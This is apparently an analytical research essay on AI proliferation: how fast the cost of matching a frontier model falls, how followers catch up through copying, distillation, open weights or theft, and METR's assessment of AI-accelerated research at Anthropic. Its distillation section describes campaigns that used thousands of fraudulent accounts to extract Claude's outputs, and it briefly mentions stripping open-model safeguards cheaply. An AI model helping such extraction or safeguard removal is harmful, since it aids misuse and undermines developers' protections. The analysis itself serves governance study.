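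In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures that make the final training run look cheaper than most outsiders had thought. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on limits to how far their models advance. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and concludes that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

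The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit includes the compute for reinforcement learning. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. That caution is fair because Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable public model.

At the price used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, so the final runs of several models at or near the frontier in 2026 cost less than that, even though the long-term trend is for the cost of frontier runs to grow 3.5-fold each year. Anthropic's total spending kept rising. It used at least $5.93 billion of compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, and a single 10^26 FLOP run would account for less than 4% of that. At Anthropic, at least, the frontier is getting more expensive mainly because of spending outside the final run.

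*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan goes further. He thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer that doesn't limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

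If this continues, newcomers will mostly lack knowledge, because the final training run costs far less than the research that determines how to do it. Whether newcomers can be kept out would then depend on whether the discoveries stay inside the companies that paid for them. backslashN worries about plans to slow AI down by monitoring large groups of chips. These plans assume that nobody outside the monitored sites has enough compute to build something dangerous, which may soon be false.

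Kaplan's figures also show that estimates based on pre-training, such as the threefold historical estimate, leave out gains from later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, so most of the improvement must have come from later training.

### From $225 million to $1 million

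These rates can replace the illustrative ones in the earlier formula, *T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*f*), where *C* is the original cost, *B* is the newcomer's budget and *f* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. This factor is the yearly growth in chip price-performance multiplied by the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. With sixfold algorithmic progress, *f* is 1.41 × 6, or about 8.5. The cost of a $225 million run would then fall to $1 million in ln(225) / ln(8.5) years, or about two and a half.

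The table also includes a programme that costs $5 billion, about what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Years for a $225 million run to fall to $1 million | Years for a $5 billion programme to fall to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 20-fold | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A small company or a university laboratory could raise $1 million, and richer groups could match the system sooner. At sixfold progress, a group with $100 million could match a first AGI that cost $1 billion after about 13 months, and one that cost $100 billion after a little over three years. Matching the $100 billion system would cost $1 million after five and a half years, or eight years at threefold progress.

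The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, although the data on chips end in 2021 and the data on catching up cover only about two years. It also assumes that the abilities that make a system an AGI become cheaper as fast as the abilities that benchmarks measure. If benchmark scores exaggerate progress, costs will take longer to fall than calculated.

The newcomer also needs access to the chips, data and methods, and the $1 million does not pay for its staff. The $5 billion column may overstate the wait because it assumes the newcomer repeats every experiment instead of starting from the ideas that worked.

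### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times. As newcomers used smaller runs to match an old system, they would gain less from such improvements, so the cost of matching it would fall more slowly.

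The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses in its review. The paper's experiments compare the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the Transformer, the design behind current models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from only two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

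On this account, much of the measured progress came from developers using the same few inventions at ever larger scale. The paper estimates that the improvement at 10^23 FLOP is only 2.23-fold a year. With that rate, the $225 million run would take 4.7 years to fall to $1 million, and the $5 billion programme would take 7.4 years.

The evidence is weak in places. The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 FLOP extrapolates the trend to 100,000 times more compute, and the paper does not account for better data or later training. Epoch AI also points out that models got better over the past year with little growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with improvements that depend on scale. Anthropic's disclosure that record-setting models stayed below 10^26 FLOP supports that objection.

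The newcomer's run could also stay large enough to keep much of the benefit of methods that work best at scale. In the sixfold example, chips have become 2.4 times cheaper by the time the run costs $1 million, so that money buys about 10^24 FLOP.

### Limits on chips

Chip designers may eventually run out of ways to get more computing power per dollar of hardware. They have relied partly on packing transistors more densely and partly on specialised designs. Some gains, such as those from calculating with less precise numbers, are hard to repeat many times.

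If chips stopped improving, newcomers would be delayed only a little, because algorithms account for most of the fall in cost. If algorithms alone cut the cost sixfold a year, the $225 million run would reach $1 million after 3.0 years instead of 2.5, and the $5 billion programme after 4.8 years instead of 4.0. If demand from the leading companies caused a shortage that doubled the price of renting a chip, a newcomer would wait about four months longer at the usual rate of decline.

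If algorithmic progress stopped and only chips improved, the run's cost would take almost 16 years to fall to $1 million, and the programme's almost 25. High costs could therefore keep small groups out for decades only if algorithmic progress nearly ended. Every ability must require some minimum training compute, but nobody knows how far that minimum is below what today's runs use.

### Secrecy and the cost of data

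Algorithmic progress lowers a newcomer's costs only if the newcomer learns of it. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to make discoveries and keep them secret, which would widen their lead. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's training compute puts it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. OpenAI also hesitated before publishing measurements of how well its models predict text, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, according to its *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A competitor could not learn how to build such a model from either company's figures.

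Keeping training data private may make a system harder to match than keeping algorithms private would. Epoch AI's review attributes most of the recent progress to better data, partly based on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered text from the web. They now filter it heavily, write much of their own material and pay specialists to create more. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Estimates of training compute don't include this spending, so a model that looks cheap to train may have needed very expensive data.

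A newcomer can avoid some of that expense through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires access to a stronger model, and the first developer of AGI could refuse to let outsiders use its system.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not distil American models, reuse proven ideas or learn from leaks. But Chinese companies have large research staffs of their own. A small group that depends almost entirely on published work would be set back far more, so secrecy could delay small groups for much longer than large companies or states.

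### The cost of running the model

A group that has trained a comparable system still has to pay to run it, and difficult tasks can require a lot of computing. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A task that takes a human expert one minute needs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. No model the institute tested could complete one 20-hour cyberattack exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens.

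Developers can also spend less on training and more on running the model, since a cheaply trained model may match an expensive one by working longer on each problem. On software tasks, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved success rates by about 25%. Estimates that count only training compute include the saving on training but omit the added cost of running the model.

Running costs are falling too. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of five to ten each year, even after accounting for the number of tokens models use. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a week-long task that uses a billion tokens would cost $5,000. A group with $1 million could pay for 200 such tasks, and a company with $1 billion could pay for 200,000. Small groups could therefore afford to run an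 AGI, though they would get much less work out of it than large companies would. Yudkowsky's argument requires only one careless builder, which could be a small group.

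## How do followers catch up, and why do some well-funded ones fail?

Followers already match the leaders' systems, usually within a year. A few rich American companies are the closest. The leading Chinese developers are further behind, and they also publish most of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### How far behind the followers are

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of months since a closed model first scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the lag does not show how long Z.ai would need to reach that score. The measure still suits the question of how AGI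 would spread, because a group trying to match the first AGI would have a fixed target.

The answer also depends on the test. Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Its *Open-weight models* also includes results from a separate hacking index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

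| Test | Followers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI, general ability, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 |
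| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | Open-weight models | 8 to 10 |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that followers tune their models to the public ones.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) found that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast with each new type of model. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. They took only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first reliable agent. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew from three months in October 2025 to four in the first half of 2026.

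The most recent figures favour the leaders. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method, so these scores are not comparable with those from June. The article predicts that the lag, now three to six months, will grow to as much as nine because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. The scores were closer on LiveBench, another benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A small gap on one test is weak evidence of a short lag, though, especially when the other measures give different results.

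### Copying ideas

Ideas are the easiest thing for followers to copy. A follower can read about an idea in a paper, hire someone who has used it, or see that a competitor's product works and try to work out how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. Several other developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, needed about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

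A follower that copies ideas avoids paying for experiments that fail. A leader can make copying harder by publishing less, but once it sells a product, followers can see that the product works.

Copying the leader saves less than it might seem to. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share of their research computing to final training runs, since they could skip experiments the leader had already done. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood everything about a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own.

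Researchers who change jobs can bring details that no paper contains. The chief executive of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist of Tencent both returned to China from the United States. But most movement favours the leaders. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study which found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leaders can offer higher pay and more computing power for experiments. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI.

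### Distillation

A follower can also distil the leader's model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that this now usually means training on text collected from the stronger model, which requires only an account with the leader. The term originally meant teaching a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible answer.

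In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on customers in China. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Based on technical traces such as internet addresses and details attached to the requests, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

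The companies wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. They could train directly on its answers, or have it write practice problems for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

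MeriTalk reports that in September, three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai. The agencies named models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets, along with Claude.

Distillation is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $500,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The follower still has to pay for reinforcement learning, which is also required for reasoning over many kinds of task.

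Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation is useful but far from the main cause of their progress, and that losing it would not greatly hamper them. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses their distillation campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports, so it has an interest in the stronger claim. Its figures measure how hard the companies tried to extract Claude's abilities, but not how much their models improved as a result.

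Leaders can make distillation harder, but doing so also makes things somewhat harder for ordinary customers. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some types of account more strictly and shares information with competitors. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. A later change to Claude restricts how software can reuse its reasoning, and Anthropic warns that some customers may have to adjust their programs. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that measures to block misuse in general also make a product harder to use.

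### Open weights and theft

Open weights let a newcomer start from a finished model instead of training one from scratch. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At $225 million per 10^26 FLOP, that run would cost about $13 million, and Anysphere didn't pay for it or for the experiments that led to it.

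Developers can also legally train a new model on text generated by an open one. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, did its own pre-training for a model called Inkling but used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models. Newcomers can move quickly in this environment. Some Chinese companies started building general-purpose models only after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and many of them approached the best open-weight models in just six months (Willison, 2025).

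Chinese open-weight models have also spread among American businesses. In November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on this (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and concluded that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leaders' models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. That figure excludes use by people who run the models on their own machines.

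The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, but they also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. The programme would give developers public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. This would help newcomers, regardless of its effect on China's influence.

A leader cannot stop its competitors from publishing weights, but they may stop on their own. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, which it released in 2026. Alibaba has kept its largest Qwen 4 model closed, and the House report mentions claims that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. People would still have the weights they had already downloaded, so newcomers could always start from the best open-weight model released so far.

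Stolen weights would save even more, because a thief would immediately have the leader's model without training it and would only have to pay to run it. The files are small for their value. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single hard drive. Leaders can make theft harder by keeping the weights on a few well-guarded machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Stolen code or training notes would be less immediately useful than weights, but would help a follower build the next model too. The distillation campaigns took outputs, not weights.

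### Why money has not been enough

Rich companies can struggle to reach the frontier even with many ways to copy the leaders. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a cutting-edge model now costs, and judged in mid-2026 that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were not succeeding despite the spending.

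xAI (now SpaceXAI) is the clearest case. In July 2025, two years after its founding, it launched Grok 4, which scored 147 on the Epoch AI index, level with OpenAI's o3. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it labels these figures speculative. At the same price per FLOP as before, Grok 4's final run would have cost about $1.1 billion and GPT-5's about $150 million. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute.

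Money got xAI, a new company, to the frontier in two years but did not keep it there. By the second quarter of 2026, key staff were leaving, and the company was handing its first giant data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic because it could not use the facility.

At the end of 2025, Meta had more than 80% as much computing power as Anthropic. Second Thoughts attributed Meta's poor results to dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership, and saw no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge model from the company. That assessment now looks too harsh, since Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. By September, Meta and SpaceXAI had models that ranked above Kimi K3, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

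Google's problem was mostly its products. Fewer than 1% of respondents in an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding, and engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude. Yet in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can lose customers and still be able to build a dangerous system, so commercial failure is weak evidence that AGI would not spread.

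The unsuccessful companies probably lacked tacit knowledge, among other things. This is the know-how people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. Nobody has measured it directly. But when a developer uses several times as much compute as its competitor and gets a slightly worse model, it has probably made worse choices about data, methods or experiments.

Second Thoughts describes how an early lead can reinforce itself, because success attracts investors, customers and talented staff, who make further success more likely. But a company doesn't need a large staff. According to Qian, DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

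Customers can also show a developer what its model gets wrong. Kimi K3 scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, but they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around its models. A newcomer without users would have to learn from testers or buy a company that already has this experience. SpaceX did the latter in August 2026, when it acquired Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion. Cursor has since become involved in training Grok.

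Followers can also buy training data. Qian cites a projection that later stages of training, which use specialised tasks and expert-written answers, will take about 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing by late 2026. Chinese developers buy such tasks and answers, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms supply some of them.

A shortage of chips is harder to overcome with clever research. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that better ideas, copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute at the frontier, partly because leaders can also copy followers' ideas. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. Export controls therefore slow Chinese followers, but not an American company with enough money.

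### Matching a system that its owner keeps private

Most of this evidence concerns systems that the leader sells. The developer of the first AGI might instead use it only inside the company or share it with a few trusted customers. Followers then could not distil it or study its behaviour, but they could still learn from papers, former employees, open-weight models and any weaker models the leader kept selling. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese lag would roughly double without distillation, proven ideas and leaks, which suggests that secrecy would delay large followers considerably but not keep them out.

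The closest thing to a test of whether restricting access holds followers back is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026. Five months later, an American frontier developer reported that Z.ai's latest open-weight model could build complete software exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House chairmen conclude that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Restricting access evidently did not keep others from gaining that ability for long. But Anthropic had announced the model and described its abilities, and leading companies released other powerful models in the meantime. An AGI that nobody outside the company knew about would be harder to match.

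Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricted releases would be only a temporary setback. Independent start-ups would suffer most, while large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi could use their own data instead.

Leaders already keep new models private before releasing them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Mythos before Anthropic released Fable 5. The lag between leader and follower is usually measured from the leader's release, so it understates how long the leader has had the system to itself. If a leader waits four months to release a model and a follower releases its match four months later, the leader has had that ability to itself for up to eight months, or less if the follower also held its model back.

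### Whether a copy is a comparable system

A model that matches the first AGI on benchmarks may still lack some of the AGI's abilities. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. But it scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Ten weeks before Kimi K3's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). The hacking results fit that estimate better than the general benchmarks do.

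Distilled models can be just as uneven. One small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but it scored 49.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. Smaller models lost more ability. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillers do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

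A distilled model of that kind would not be a comparable system, but a careless builder only needs to match the first AGI at whatever made it able to destroy the world. Some dangerous abilities are already available in open models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Users can also strip an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, according to the House report.

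A well-funded follower could eventually train, without distillation, a model that matched the first AGI in every important respect. If it published the weights, newcomers could download that model instead of developing their own, and would need only enough chips to run it. High development costs can therefore keep small groups out only until a follower publishes such a model.

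## Would AGI lower the cost of a second AGI or widen the first developer's lead?

AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI could do it. The AGI's owner could use it to develop the next model faster, and could sell its services to pay for more chips. But the same research would produce cheaper ways to build AI, and other groups would benefit from whatever they managed to rent, copy or rediscover.

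Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the benefit to followers a "slipstream effect". If frontier models could automate AI research and make algorithms more efficient, the compute needed for dangerous capabilities might fall quickly because the leaders had built such large models. Kembery is unsure how far this would go. Efficiency may reach an unknown limit, and better frontier models might make small models easier to build but less profitable. A company that can cheaply rent an excellent model has little reason to train its own. A state still has reason to train one if it wants a system nobody else can switch off, and so does a group whose plans the model's owner would refuse to assist.

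### What METR found inside Anthropic

According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and had some part in more than 90% of it, by Anthropic's own measure. The company also counted more than 30,000 research and engineering agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) running at once on its internal platform.

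Those figures show how much Anthropic uses Claude, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, past data on training efficiency, training compute figures and staff survey results. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

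METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it considers that estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

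Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three such models, which finished training between July and October.

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Counting lines of code does not provide much better evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

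METR's own figure could also be too high. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on "messy" tasks may have sped up less. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the figure could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

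Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on the removed material. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it free access to their models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company is withholding exactly what drives the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently believes in something like the slipstream effect, since a roadmap would be harmless if competitors couldn't follow it.

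METR examined only Anthropic, so its assessment cannot show whether the company is pulling away from its competitors. If OpenAI's pace has doubled too, the gap between them may not have changed. An earlier acceleration did not leave followers behind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Other developers built their own within months. But they could see OpenAI's reasoning model at work, whereas a company can use AI researchers for a long time without showing anyone how.

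### Do chips or researchers limit progress?

How much an AGI would speed up its owner's research depends on whether AI research is mainly short of researchers or of computing power for experiments. If it is short of researchers, thousands of automated researchers would speed it up greatly, and a follower that rented some of them would gain too. If it is short of computing power, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for results, so the owner would gain less and a follower with few chips would gain very little.

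Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that computing power is the only limit. They measure a model's ability by its time horizon *Y*, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

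Efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

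To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at a similar slope in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They consider this evidence limited. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. On this basis, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

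These forecasts cannot settle whether AI researchers would speed up progress, because the model assumes they would not, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. An appendix adds the labour of human researchers, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of *E* + α × growth of labour]

If AI counts as labour, a sudden increase in AI researchers would speed up progress even if the supply of chips grew no faster. The size of the effect depends on α, which nobody has measured for AI research. The equation assumes that labour can always replace some compute, which may stop being true when researchers far outnumber the experiments they can run.

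Waiting for experiments could limit how much research speeds up, even if staff become far more productive. If staff work takes 55% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 45%, making the staff 12 times as productive would about double the pace. Making them infinitely productive would raise it only to 2.2 times the original pace.

*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of informal estimates for the start of April 2026, applies similar reasoning. It estimates that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. METR's estimate for October is far higher. Unless METR is wrong, either AI became much more useful in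 six months or these limits constrained progress less than the April estimates assumed.

METR's staff had also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, according to a German version of the assessment in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They are nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens one explanation Todd gave in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* for a jump in Anthropic's scores in early 2026, which was that the company had increased training compute by an unusual amount.

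The finding is some evidence against the view that only compute matters, but it does not refute it. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve faster when compute for experiments grows faster. METR found no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and is not confident in the result.

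AI researchers may also loosen the limit by finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who says better compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the acceleration. Such gains help a leader that is short of chips, but once they spread, they help a follower even more because it has fewer chips.

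### What followers would gain

With algorithms becoming six times as efficient and chips 1.41 times cheaper each year, the cost of a $225 million training run falls to $1 million in about two and a half years. If AI research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but chips improved no faster, algorithms would become six times as efficient every six months. A follower that learned all the new methods could then do the run for $1 million after about 17 months. If the AGI's owner kept all the extra discoveries secret and everyone else continued at the old pace, the follower would still need about two and a half years.

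Followers could also rent AI researchers from the owner, and some developers may already do something similar. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most of Google DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models as part of a computing deal. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal models do. If so, Anthropic's customers would be gaining more than OpenAI's own staff.

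The owner would still gain more than its customers, because it can use new models first and run far more copies of them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates very roughly that the owner has 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A rented AI researcher might supply some of the tacit knowledge that several rich companies seem to have lacked. But if the owner left its research records out of the training data for the models it sells, the rented researcher would know little about how the owner built its best systems.

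### A faster leader and a fixed target

The Epoch Capabilities Index can help quantify the two effects. The top score rose about 7 points in six months, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 157 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, a pace of 14 points a year.

Suppose a leader is 7 points ahead of a follower and both gain 14 points a year. If AI research then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year, the gap grows from 7 points to 21 after a year. But the follower still reaches the leader's original level in six months. A faster leader can therefore widen its lead without stopping others from reaching the level it had before speeding up.

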